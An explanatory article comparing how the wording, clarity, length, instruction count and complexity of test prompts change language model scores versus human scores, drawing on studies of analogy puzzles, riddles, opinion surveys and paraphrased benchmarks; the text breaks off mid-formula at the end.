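# How the complexity, clarity, length and number of instructions of a prompt affect language model test scores, compared with human scores

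## What a test score measures and how the input can change it

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models. Researchers test what a model can do by giving it benchmarks, which are sets of questions or tasks in fields such as mathematics or programming, and reporting the share it gets right. They often compare this score with that of people who took the same test.

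A test score, for a person or a model, depends on both ability and how the tester presents the question. A pupil may fail an arithmetic problem because of one unfamiliar word. *Dating the Model* (2026) notes, in a review of earlier experiments, that a model's score can shift substantially when only the separators or spacing in a prompt change. Whether such changes affect models more than people is a separate question, and the answer may well be different for a clumsy sentence than for a very long document.

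### From question to score

An item is one question or task in a test, together with its scoring rule. The tester puts the item in a prompt, which is everything the model receives as input, including the item, instructions on how to answer, and perhaps some solved examples or a background text. Educational testers use the word "prompt" more narrowly. The *Assessment Glossary* of the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) in the United States defines it as the question, stimulus or instructions that elicit a response. A model draws on its training and the prompt, while a human test-taker draws on the prompt and on things outside it, such as years of taking exams and a fair idea of what examiners want.

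Software splits the prompt into tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. A token is often a word or part of a word. The model uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. This repeats until the software picks a token that marks the end. Developers have trained many recent models, called reasoning models, to write out intermediate steps before they answer.

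The answer then has to be marked. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026), a guide from the company that makes Claude, divides markers into programs, people and other models. A program that compares the answer with a key is fast, cheap and repeatable, but it can reject a correct answer written in a different form. If it searches for "26", for example, it will mark "twenty-six" wrong. Human experts set the standard of quality but are the most expensive. For free-form answers, testers increasingly use a second language model, a method they call "LLM-as-a-judge".

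The marks that second model gives also depend on its own prompt. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2 marked answers to physics questions. Its average error was about 0.19 of the available marks when it worked without a solution, 0.11 when the prompt included the correct solution and 0.36 when the prompt included a false one. Human markers differed from one another by about 0.05. Ivanova (2024) also warns in *Toward Best Research Practices in AI Psychology* that an item that is hard for the model under test may also be hard for the model that marks it.

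On subjective questions, a model may be marked wrong for giving the answer most people would give. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) took 30 items from each of nine benchmark tasks on matters such as irony, morality and social situations, and collected 2,685 judgments from 117 people. On average, the human answers agreed with the official key only 69.7% of the time. On one task, which asks whether a remark is supportive, agreement was 45%, where guessing would give 50%. The study deliberately used subjective tasks, so the same figures shouldn't be expected for arithmetic.

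### Why two runs of the same prompt can differ

A tester who sends the same prompt twice may get a right answer and then a wrong one. The main cause is sampling. The software usually draws the next token at random, with the more probable tokens more likely to come up, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours them. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes the usual method, a formula called softmax. If the model gives token i a raw score z_i, then the probability of that token at temperature T is

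p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where the sum runs over all possible tokens. Suppose that only two tokens are in play and the first scores one point higher. At T = 1 the first token comes up about 73% of the time, at T = 0.5 about 88%, and at T = 2 about 62%. As T approaches zero, the first token wins every draw. A temperature of zero should therefore give the same answer every time.

In practice, repeating a test often doesn't produce the same answers. Companies that host models process many users' requests in batches. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give slightly different totals, and the size of the batch can change that order. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and everything after it may change too. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) quotes an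 analysis by the company Thinking Machines Lab that names batch size, which varies with the load on the server, as the primary reason. *Dating the Model* describes a less obvious cause. Some services insert the current date into hidden instructions before the user's text, so a tester who repeats a test a week later unknowingly sends a different prompt.

The effect of this noise depends on the task. In the physics-marking experiment, the error of unaided marking stayed between 0.185 and 0.197 at temperatures between 0 and 0.8. Swapping a correct solution for a false one changed the error far more. Agents, which are models that use tools over many steps, have more chances to go wrong. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports 60,000 attempts by agents, in which total scores varied substantially between runs with identical settings, even at temperature zero.

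A model has some chance of succeeding on each test item, and testers estimate that chance by running the item repeatedly. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) gives the example of AIME 2025, a competition mathematics test with only 30 questions, which the firm Artificial Analysis runs ten times. Anthropic calculates that an agent with a 75% chance of success on each attempt will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time. If a tester runs two wordings of a question once each, any difference between the results may be due to chance.

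### The ability behind the score

Repeating a test reduces the effect of luck on the score, but it doesn't show what the score measures. Educational testing has worked on that problem for decades. Its central term is the construct, the ability or other characteristic that a test's designers set out to measure. Mathematical reasoning is one example, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out that it can't be measured directly the way height can. Testers infer the ability from the answers.

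A mathematics test with hard vocabulary also measures reading. Suppose one question describes a merchant who procured 12 consignments of 8 earthenware vessels and subsequently relinquished 70 vessels. A pupil who can multiply and subtract may get stuck at "relinquished" and leave the answer blank, while a classmate with the same mathematical ability and a larger vocabulary gets full marks. Their scores differ because of their reading. Testers use the term construct-irrelevant variance for differences in scores that come from something other than the construct the test is meant to measure. *Validity*, a chapter of the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the joint guide of three American professional bodies, gives a similar example of a mathematics test that relies too heavily on reading skills that English learners may lack.

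Features of a test that are unrelated to the ability being measured can make scores too low or too high. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, the psychologist Samuel Messick (1995) called the first problem construct-irrelevant difficulty, which can come from undue reading demands. He called the second construct-irrelevant easiness, where a stray clue or a familiar passage lets someone answer correctly without the ability in question.

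Evidence from American school tests suggests that a question's wording can affect scores. In *Final Report of Language Background as a Variable in NAEP Mathematics Performance*, Abedi, Lord and Plummer (1997) analysed national mathematics tests that eighth-grade pupils took in 1990 and 1992. Pupils who mainly spoke another language at home scored lower than those who mostly spoke English, and the relationship was stronger on longer questions and on questions with more complex language. This is a correlation, and long questions may be hard for other reasons. In *Accommodations for English Language Learner Students*, Sato, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2010) tested the cause more directly by comparing original mathematics items with versions in simpler language. WestEd, which ran the study, reports that the simpler wording left the mathematics under test unchanged and measured English learners'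 skills more accurately. This matters when comparing models with people, because wording that a fluent reader handles easily can make a language learner get the question wrong.

What counts as irrelevant depends on the construct, and Messick called this question "tricky and contentious". Skill in communicating mathematical ideas is arguably a contaminant in a test of mathematical knowledge, but it is part of the target if the construct is the broader "mathematical power" described in one American curriculum standard. Language model benchmarks raise the same question. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measuring what Matters* that benchmarks of abstract abilities such as "reasoning" especially need a check that they measure what their designers intend. That check requires first defining what the ability includes.

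### One word problem in six versions

Most of the experiments vary one or more of five properties of the prompt, which can be called input characteristics. Wording is the choice, order and layout of the words, with the meaning held fixed. Clarity is how readily the text leads a reader to one interpretation. Length is the number of tokens in the input. The number of instructions is the number of separate requirements that the response must meet. Complexity is the amount of work the solution demands, which depends on how many steps it takes and how much each step relies on earlier ones.

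| Version | Text | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | A baker makes 12 trays of rolls. Each tray holds 8 rolls. She sells 70 rolls. How many rolls does she have left? | 12 × 8 = 96; 96 − 70 = 26 | 26 |
| Reworded | A baker puts rolls on trays, 8 to a tray, and fills 12 trays. If customers buy 70 rolls, how many remain? | the same | 26 |
| Unclear | A baker fills 12 trays with 8 rolls. She sells 70. How many does she have left? | the same | 26 |
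| Longer | A baker has a shop on a quiet corner. The shop has a green door, and a bell rings when a customer comes in. The baker makes 12 trays of rolls. Each tray holds 8 rolls. She sells 70 rolls. How many rolls does she have left? | the same | 26 |
| More instructions | The plain text, and then: Answer in one sentence. Use fewer than ten words. Spell the number out. End with the word "rolls". | the same | twenty-six |
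| More steps | A baker makes 12 trays of rolls. Each tray holds 8 rolls. She sells 70 rolls and gives half of the rest to a neighbour. Then she bakes 2 more trays. How many rolls does she have now? | 12 × 8 = 96; 96 − 70 = 26; 26 ÷ 2 = 13; 2 × 8 = 16; 13 + 16 = 29 | 29 |

The reworded, unclear, longer and many-instruction versions are matched variants of the plain item. Each changes one characteristic but still needs one multiplication and one subtraction, with the same numbers. If a test-taker reliably solves the plain version but fails one of these, arithmetic is not the cause. But the version with more steps requires a halving, a second multiplication and an addition. A lower score on it can be a correct result, because a test-taker may fail it for lack of the ability the test is meant to measure.

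The four variants stay matched only if the tester is careful. In the unclear version, "12 trays with 8 rolls" could mean 8 rolls on each tray or 8 in all, but a reader can rule out the second meaning because a baker with 8 rolls cannot sell 70. If the 70 were a 5, both readings would work, giving answers of 91 and 3, and the score would depend on guessing which one the examiner meant. The longer version roughly doubles the word count with sentences that contain no numbers. If one of them said that the shop opened 15 years ago, the solver would also have to decide which numbers matter, which many teachers would call part of mathematics. The version with extra instructions still tests the same arithmetic as long as the marker scores the number separately from the format. A single mark for the whole response would also depend on whether the solver followed rules about sentence length.

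Complexity is often part of the construct, and the other characteristics usually aren't. But the number of instructions is part of it in a test of following instructions, and length is part of it in a test of finding facts in long documents. Complexity can also be a contaminant, for example when a reading test requires long division. In the table, the version with more steps has 38 words and the plain one has 23, so a drop in score could come from length as well as from complexity, and separating the two effects requires statistical analysis.

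### Why models might react differently from people

To find out whether bad wording lowers models' scores more than people's, a researcher has to give both the same versions of a question and compare how much each score changes. Nothing so far implies that models are affected more. There are reasons to expect some difference, but they do not establish its size or direction.

One difference between people and language models is how they take in text. A person can skim a problem, jump to the question at the end and go back for the numbers. A typical language model processes the prompt in order, and its computation at each token uses only that token and the ones before it. If the question comes last, it can't affect how the model processes the numbers. A reasoning model can partly make up for this by copying the relevant facts into its working, where it processes them again after the question.

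The training text can also affect a model's score. Some phrasings are more common in it than others, and a model may rely on these patterns instead of the meaning. Ivanova gives the example of a sentence in which a racecar zooms by a school bus because "it" was going so fast. A solver can work out what "it" refers to from the association between "racecar" and "fast", without understanding the scene. Researchers checked for such shortcuts in a well-known set of pronoun puzzles by deleting the first half of each sentence, or the candidate nouns, which should have made the puzzles unsolvable. Models still scored above chance. In Messick's terms, this is irrelevant easiness, and a rewording that breaks the association would lower the score. People also take shortcuts, but not necessarily the same ones. Ivanova also suggests that dialect, capitalisation and punctuation may alter a model's answers,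 because the model uses them as cues to what sort of writer to imitate.

A model taking an automated test usually cannot ask what a question means. A candidate in an examination room can sometimes ask whether a question means 8 rolls on each tray or 8 in all. If a model replies with that question, a program that checks for a number will mark it wrong. Anthropic describes a case from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of computing tasks, in which an item can require a script without specifying where to save it, while the scoring program checks one particular location. A competent programmer working alone from the same text could fail that item too. A fair comparison therefore has to let both people and models ask for clarification, or let neither do so.

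## What it means for a model to be more sensitive than people

Suppose a model scores 90% on a test, and 75% after someone rewrites the questions in clumsier language. This 15-point drop is the model's sensitivity to the rewriting. The drop alone doesn't show that the model is more sensitive than people, because the clumsier questions may be harder for everyone. If people also lose 15 points, the rewriting has made the test worse. If people lose only 2 points, most of the model's loss comes from something that hardly affects people.

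Differential sensitivity, which takes four scores to calculate, is the model's change in score minus the human change:

differential sensitivity = (model on variant − model on original) − (people on variant − people on original)

If people lose 2 points in the example, the difference is −15 − (−2) = −13 points. A negative value means that the change hurt the model more than it hurt people, and a positive value means that it hurt people more. The result doesn't depend on who scores higher overall, so a model can beat people on both versions of the test and still be more sensitive to the change.

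Many experiments report only the model's scores on the two versions of a prompt. Their designers write variants that they expect people to find equally easy, in effect assuming that human scores would not change. That assumption may be reasonable when the variant only adds a stray space, but it needs checking when a paragraph has been rewritten.

### Moving the blank cell in a number puzzle

A digit matrix is a three-by-three grid of numbers that follows a hidden rule, with one cell left blank. If the rows are 2 3 4, then 3 4 5, then 4 5 and a blank, the answer is 6. The psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu invented these puzzles for a 2023 paper in which GPT-3 outscored people on them. In their puzzles, the blank was always in the bottom right corner.

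Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested whether such results hold when the puzzles change slightly. They made one variant that kept the same rules but put the blank in a randomly chosen cell, and another that replaced the digits with symbols. They recruited 301 people online, who each solved ten puzzles of a single kind, and tested 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the original puzzles and both variants.

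| | Original | Blank moved | Change | Symbols | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5% | 77.1% | +5.6 | 70.4% | −1.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.3% | 48.0% | −33.3 | 79.0% | −2.3 |
| GPT-4 | 81.0% | 47.7% | −33.3 | 79.2% | −1.8 |

For GPT-4 and the moved blank, the differential sensitivity is −33.3 − 5.6 = −38.9 points. GPT-4 scored higher than people on the original layout but lower when the blank was moved, so a test using only one layout would have led to the opposite conclusion from a test using only the other about which was better at these puzzles.

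Chance can't explain a gap of that size. The 95% margin of error would be about 4.5 points either way if every answer were independent, but it is somewhat wider because each person gave ten answers. Different people solved each version, so the human gain of 5.6 points may partly reflect differences between the groups. Even if the true human change were zero, the differential would still be 33 points.

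Lewis and Mitchell also checked whether the models could find the blank in the new layout. When asked for its position in a simple grid, GPT-4 was right in all nine cases and GPT-3.5 in six. One possible explanation, which the experiment did not test, is that a model can fill a blank in the last cell by continuing the text, as it was trained to do, but can't do this when the blank is in the middle.

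Replacing digits with symbols made almost no difference to the scores of people or models. GPT-4's differential is under one point, though the two sets of puzzles don't match exactly, because the symbol set left out puzzles in which numbers rise or fall in steps. In the University of Amsterdam's *Why GPT can't think like humans* (2025), Lewis and Mitchell conclude that the models' ability to generalise across variations is "still significantly weaker than human cognition". The symbol puzzles are an exception. A model can be far more sensitive than people to one change and no more sensitive to another, so a differential applies only to the change it was measured on.

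### Why the scale matters

A test-taker who gets every question right may be able to answer harder ones too, so a change can make the questions harder without lowering the score. Testers call this a ceiling effect. Someone guessing on four-option questions scores about 25%, and a harder version can't push that score much lower. This is a floor effect. It may be why people's and models' scores on Lewis and Mitchell's hardest letter puzzles were low on every version and changed little.

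A common remedy is to measure change in log-odds. The odds of a correct answer are the chance of getting it right divided by the chance of getting it wrong, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

In log-odds, the same change in percentage points is larger near 0% or 100% than near 50%. A rise from 50% to 60% adds about 0.4, while a rise from 89% to 99% adds about 2.5.

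On the digit matrices with the moved blank, GPT-4's odds fell from 4.26 to 0.91, a change of −1.54 in log-odds. People's odds rose from 2.51 to 3.37, a change of +0.29. The differential is −1.54 − 0.29 = −1.83. Moving the blank multiplied GPT-4's odds by 0.21 and people's by 1.34.

The model was more sensitive here on both scales. Any scale that ranks higher scores above lower ones would give the same result, because the model's score went down while people's went up. When both scores fall, which fell more can depend on the scale, as in an invented case where a model drops from 95% to 85% and people drop from 60% to 45%.

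| | Original | Variant | Change in points | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 95% | 85% | −10 | −1.21 |
| People | 60% | 45% | −15 | −0.61 |
| Differential | | | +5 | −0.60 |

With the new wording, the model's errors rose from 5 in a hundred to 15, and people's rose from 40 to 55. People are therefore more sensitive in percentage points, but the model is more sensitive in log-odds. Percentage points are useful for estimating how many extra mistakes to expect. Log-odds make more sense if the new wording adds a similar amount of difficulty for every test-taker, because a strong test-taker would then lose fewer points than one who scores near 50%. When the two scales disagree, deciding who is more sensitive requires a reason to prefer one of them.

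Log-odds don't fully remove the problem, because the formula divides by zero at a score of 100% and treats 0% as the bottom of the scale even when guessing would earn 25%. It's better to start with questions that aren't very easy or very hard for people or the model.

### Changing the order and wording of stories

Scores in Lewis and Mitchell's experiment with stories hit the ceiling. Each of its 18 problems begins with a short story. In one, a mule sees some pears, suspects that they are rotten and wants to find out, but can't reach them. The solver then decides which of two other stories is the better analogy, or whether they are equally good. Both describe similar events, involving a girl named Cindy and some records she can't afford, but the causes differ. In the correct story, she suspects that the records are bad and wants to buy them to see if she is right. In the other, she wants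 the records and decides that they are probably boring only after seeing the price.

GPT-4 chose the correct story in all 18 problems when it came first and in 13 when it came second. People were right 78% of the time in both orders. The differential is about −28 points, and it has no finite value in log-odds because one of GPT-4's scores was perfect. GPT-4 got five problems right only when the correct story came first, and none right only when it came second. If order made no difference, five such changes would all go the same way about one time in 16. That alone is weak evidence, but GPT-4 had also done better with the correct story first in the data of Webb, Holyoak and Lu, with 16 correct against 11.

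Lewis and Mitchell also noticed that the correct story often resembled the first story sentence by sentence, while the wrong one did not, so a solver could pick the right answer by matching sentences. They rewrote the correct stories to remove this clue. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86% to 72%, and people's fell from 78% to 70%, so the model's drop doesn't by itself show a weakness peculiar to it. In Messick's terms, the original stories had some irrelevant easiness, and people seem to have benefited from it too.

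The differential for the rewritten stories is about −5 points, with a margin of roughly 19 points either way, so it could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 answered only 36 questions on each version (18 stories in two orders) and got five fewer right on the rewritten one. If it had lost as large a share of its correct answers as people did, it would have got three fewer right. Lewis and Mitchell say that 18 stories are too few to settle the matter.

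### Did the models fail at analogy or at counting?

A large differential shows that a change affected the model more than people, but not which of the model's abilities failed. Lewis and Mitchell's letter puzzles led to a dispute about this. In a typical puzzle, a b c d changes to a b c e, and the solver has to change i j k l in the same way. Most people answer i j k m. In the variants, the tester prints a shuffled alphabet or a list of symbols and asks the solver to use that order instead. On the simplest puzzles, people did about equally well with every alphabet, while the GPT models did much worse with the unfamiliar ones.

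*Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2024) replied to an earlier paper by Lewis and Mitchell and a similar one by Damian Hodel and Jevin West. It argued that a shuffled alphabet requires the solver to count to find each letter's position in a list, and language models were known to count badly. The models might therefore understand the analogy and still give a wrong answer.

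To test this, they let GPT-4 write and run code. Without being told to, GPT-4 used code to look up the positions of letters. It then scored about as well as the people in their experiment, whereas GPT-4 without code scored significantly lower. Of its remaining errors, 46% followed a simpler rule that also fitted the example, close to the 39% Lewis and Mitchell had found among human errors. A newly shuffled alphabet gave nearly identical results, so GPT-4 had not just memorised the published puzzles. In one group of ten puzzles it got nine wrong, and in those nine it had not used code to measure the gap between letters.

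Webb and colleagues told GPT-4 to give only the answer when it worked without code. When it used code, GPT-4 usually wrote out its reasoning at length, so some of the improvement could have come from the written reasoning rather than the counting.

Lewis and Mitchell rejected the argument for another reason. They wrote that solving these puzzles only requires understanding what "next" and "previous" mean in the order on the page, which is what they had set out to test, and not knowing that b is the sixth letter of a shuffled alphabet. GPT-4 could do this when they asked directly. It named the next letter correctly every time, and the previous one in 97% of the cases where the shuffling had moved a letter. They also pointed out that code helped less on puzzles that involve sorting a string or repairing a faulty one, and that nobody had tried it on the symbol alphabets.

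Mitchell later worked on an experiment that bears on both arguments. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Analogy Solving Like Children Can?*, Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2026) gave short letter puzzles to 62 adults, 42 children aged seven to nine and four language models from 2024. The same puzzles appeared in the Latin alphabet, the Greek alphabet and an invented list of symbols.

| | Latin | Greek | Symbols | Change, Latin to symbols | Differential against adults |
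|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% | +1 | |
| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% | +5 | |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% | −37 | −38 |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% | −22 | −23 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79% | 74% | 27% | −52 | −53 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60% | 39% | 14% | −46 | −47 |

Adults scored around 90% throughout, but they may have had ability to spare. That is less likely to explain why the children's scores didn't fall, because the children started much lower, at about the same level as Claude 3.5 and Gemma.

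Stevenson and colleagues then asked the models to name the letter or symbol one or two places before or after another. Claude 3.5 did this about equally well in all three alphabets, yet its score on the analogies fell by 22 points. GPT-4o also did this well in the Greek alphabet, but its score on the Greek analogies fell by 22 points. Difficulty finding positions therefore can't fully explain these two models' lower scores, but it seems to be part of the explanation. All four models did worse when asked for a letter two places away, and none had difficulty in any alphabet with a rule that only repeats a letter, which requires no knowledge of the order.

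### Performance and competence

The dispute depends on the difference between performance, what a test-taker does under the conditions of a test, and competence, the underlying ability. Ying and colleagues credit the psychologist Chaz Firestone (2020) with applying this distinction to comparisons between people and machines. A low score may come from how the tester administered the task. They also cite Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank (2024), who showed that auxiliary task demands can hide what a model can do. An auxiliary demand is something a task requires besides the ability under test, such as finding a letter's position in an analogy puzzle.

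Whether it is fair to remove such a demand depends on what the test is meant to measure. Letting GPT-4 count with code is like allowing calculators in a test of mathematical reasoning. If the test is meant to measure only abstract analogical reasoning, the code removes an unrelated difficulty. But Lewis and Mitchell intended the test to include picking up a new ordering from the page and working with it, and the code does part of that task.

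Test conditions can also differ between people and models. According to Ying and colleagues, Andrew Lampinen (2024) showed that it is important to match them carefully. In the digit-matrix experiment, people first solved a simple example and saw its solution, while the models' prompts contained only an instruction and the puzzle. Stevenson and colleagues limited each model's reply to ten tokens, which left no room to write out any working, while people could think before they typed. Human scores also depend on conditions. Lewis and Mitchell's online participants did better on the original digit matrices than the people in the 2023 study.

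Taking a difference of differences corrects for some of this. If the lack of an example lowers a model's score by 5 points on both versions of a test, subtracting one score from the other cancels the loss. But the effect of an obstacle that arises in only one version remains in the differential. A model hardly needs to look up positions in the ordinary alphabet, which it has memorized, but may need to in a shuffled one. The ten-token limit could also matter in only one version, if models need to write out their working only for unfamiliar alphabets. So the differentials for these models are real differences in performance, but they give an upper estimate of any difference in the ability to see analogies.

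### Newer models

The GPT models in Lewis and Mitchell's experiments date from 2023 or earlier, and none was a reasoning model. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, de Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025) repeated the experiments of Webb, Holyoak and Lu with another model, Mixtral-8x7B. They used the original kinds of puzzle, not the variants, so their work doesn't show whether later models are still sensitive to a moved blank.

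*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) compared more recent models with people on 30 riddles and on versions of them edited to remove the trick. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because Sunday is his horse's name. In the edited version he rides out on Monday, so there is nothing to puzzle over. The researchers gave both sets to nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and had 100 people answer three questions from each set.

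The models' accuracy fell from 84.9% on the real riddles to 50.7% on the edited ones, while people's rose from 50.5% to 80.5%. The differential, which is the models' change minus people's, is about −64 points. In log-odds, it is −3.1 when calculated from the raw percentages and −3.85 when estimated with a statistical model that also accounts for differences between riddles and between test-takers. All nine models did worse on the edited riddles, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest drop.

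That number reflects more than sensitivity to wording. The edit changes the correct answer, so the two versions aren't matched variants, and nearly half of the differential comes from people finding a plain question easier than a riddle. The models' starting score was also high partly because they had memorized some of the riddles. Some models could complete many riddles almost word for word from the first 40% of the text, and the better a model remembered a riddle, the worse it did on the edited version. Fascendini and colleagues discarded each person's answers to riddles that person already knew, but they couldn't do the same for the models. They also ran every model without extended reasoning, so the result doesn't show how the models would do if they worked through the question first.

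In 90.8% of the models' wrong answers to edited riddles, the model looked for a trick that the edit had removed. Their scores fell because their answers changed too little. A large drop in score can therefore mean that a model overlooked a change in the text, rather than that the change confused it.

### Surveys with no right answer

Sensitivity is easier to see in opinion surveys, because they have no correct answers and researchers can measure only how much the answers change. These surveys also call for a different standard, because a model that never changes its opinion when the question changes may be reliable but doesn't respond as people do. Ying and colleagues distinguish human-level systems, which match people's accuracy, from human-like ones, which also match people's uncertainties and mistakes.

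In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) altered questions from American opinion polls in two ways. Some changes were known to sway people, such as reversing the order of the options or turning a neutral question into a leading one. Others were typing errors and scrambled letters, which earlier research had found not to affect people's answers. The researchers asked each of nine models, from the Llama 2 family and GPT-3.5, every question 50 times.

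All nine models shifted their answers significantly in response to at least some of the typing errors and scrambled letters, and none reproduced the human pattern across all the alterations that sway people. Llama 2 models further trained on human feedback were less affected than the basic versions by the alterations that sway people, but more affected by the errors. Where the errors affected both versions, the effect was on average 81% larger in the models with the extra training. The researchers took the human results from earlier studies and tested no people themselves, so the comparison supports a conclusion about whether models or people are more sensitive, but not about how much more.

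People can also be more sensitive than models. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) asked 374 people and four models to rate behaviour from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). They edited 30 scenarios slightly, but in ways that greatly changed the meaning. For instance, cutting off an elder's beard "to shame him" became cutting it off "to shave him". People's average rating rose from −2.94 to +0.48, while GPT-4o-mini's rose only from −3.90 to −3.82.

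Across all the scenarios, people's ratings changed by 2.20 points on average, and the models' by between 0.42 and 1.25. Centaur's ratings changed the most of any model's, but hardly more than those of the ordinary Llama 3.1, which its developers had trained further on about ten million human responses from psychology experiments to make Centaur. The models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 to 0.99 on the original scenarios, but only at 0.46 to 0.64 on the edited ones. As with the riddles, the models reacted less than people did. This is an advantage when the edit is only a typing error, but a mistake when the edit changes the meaning, as swapping "shaming" and "shaving" does.

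Newer models can answer more consistently than people when a question is reworded but its meaning stays the same. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (Chidichimo, Jung and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, with records of human answers. On questions about values, people gave the same answer to reworded versions about 85% of the time. Llama 4 Scout did so about 90% of the time, and the other eight models did so 100% of the time. These results are compatible with those of Tjuatja and colleagues, who tested much older models and added spelling errors to the questions instead of rephrasing them.

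People also change their answers when they see exactly the same question again, so not all of their inconsistency is a reaction to wording. In a personality questionnaire that Chidichimo and colleagues used, people repeated their answer to a duplicated item only about 73% of the time. This figure and the 15% disagreement between paraphrases come from different questionnaires, so one can't be subtracted from the other, but they suggest that a good part of the disagreement would have appeared without any rewording.

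A model that answers consistently across paraphrases can still be sensitive to other changes. On a question about how closely people follow politics, reversing the order of the options lowered the share of people who chose one answer by 4.4 percentage points. The same reversal lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's share by 0.3 points and Mistral Small's by 10.6, even though Mistral Small had been perfectly consistent across paraphrases.

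## Changes of wording and format that keep the meaning

A change to a test question keeps its meaning if the correct answer stays the same and finding it takes the same knowledge and steps. Examples include paraphrasing the question, swapping the names of the people in it, writing "5 dollars" for "$5", and setting out the answer options differently. A tester can also reword only the instruction before the question. Researchers have tried all of these on language models, mostly without giving the same versions to people. An exception is the survey data that Chidichimo and colleagues used, in which paraphrasing changed the models' answers less often than people's.

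### Making the variants and checking them

Applying a fixed rule produces the most predictable variants. In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) used problems from GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic word problems. They made 341 variants by replacing the characters' names and 336 by rewriting the numbers, such as changing "60%" to "60 percent". They discarded any pair in which the change caused an ambiguity. Such a rule changes only a few words, so the result is easy to check, but a careless rule might change "Anna" to "Tom" without changing the pronoun "she".

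Templates can change all of a problem's wording and format. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) introduced StateBench, a benchmark in which the solver reads a long list of updates and works out the final state. A program generates each list once and prints it in six formats. The same update can appear as a line of code that stores the number 8 in a variable, an instruction to enter 8 in a spreadsheet cell, or the sentence "Alice enters the basement". These versions don't mean the same thing in the ordinary sense, but the logic of the problem is identical.

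When researchers need paraphrases of thousands of ordinary questions, they usually have a language model write them, which can change the meaning. Navarro Carranza (2025), in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, had one model paraphrase science questions for another. A program accepted a paraphrase if it wasn't empty, differed from the original and had at least 60% of its length. A paraphrase that lost the word "not" could pass all of these checks, and when Navarro Carranza read paraphrases, some had added or left out information. If the paraphrases of a question kept failing the checks, the program used the original wording, which would make the measured effect of paraphrasing too small.

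In the largest of these experiments, *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases for each of about 53,000 multiple-choice questions. As they added paraphrases, the number of different answers the tested models gave to each question rose, and the researchers took this orderly increase as a sign that the paraphrases were good. But adding a paraphrase can never reduce the number of different answers, so bad paraphrases would have produced the same pattern. The models also averaged 54% on both the first and the fifth paraphrase, which suggests that the two are equally hard but doesn't show that either one matches the original.

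Instructing GPT-4o mini to complete any sentence fragment naturally created a further risk, because one of the six benchmarks, HellaSwag, consists of unfinished passages that the test-taker is supposed to continue. Lunardi and colleagues plan to check the paraphrases by hand.

### How an average can hide the changes

The simplest measure of sensitivity is the mean drop, which is the average score on the original wording minus the average on the variants. The spread is the gap between the highest and lowest scores across versions. It tends to grow with the number of versions, even if the scores differ only by chance, so a spread over 100 formats isn't comparable with one over three. The flip rate is the share of items that a test-taker gets right in one version and wrong in another.

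An invented test of ten items shows how much these can differ.

| Version | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | 70% |
| Paraphrased | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 70% |
| New layout | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | 60% |

Paraphrasing left the score at 70%, but six of the ten items flipped, three from right to wrong and three from wrong to right. Counting only those that went from right to wrong would give a flip rate of 30%. Across all three versions, the highest and lowest scores differ by 10 points. The model got every item right in at least one version, but only three items right in all of them.

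Real tests show a milder form of this effect. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) tested about 20 models on reworded questions from several benchmarks. The median model scored 93.8% on GSM8K in the original wording. When the questions were reworded, it failed at least one new version of 18% of the questions it had originally got right, and solved at least one new version of 64% of those it had got wrong. It therefore got roughly 77% of all the questions right in every wording and 98% right in at least one.

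On 3.4% of the GSM8K questions, the result on the original wording differed from the result on most of the rewordings. Judging from the published figures, about half of these disagreements favored the original wording and half favored the rewordings, so they had little effect on the average score. Disagreements were more common on MMLU (11.3%), a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, and on TruthfulQA (15.3%), which asks about common misconceptions.

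Some flips would happen without any rewording. If a model has a probability p of answering an item correctly and its answers are independent, two runs of exactly the same prompt will disagree with probability

2p(1 − p)

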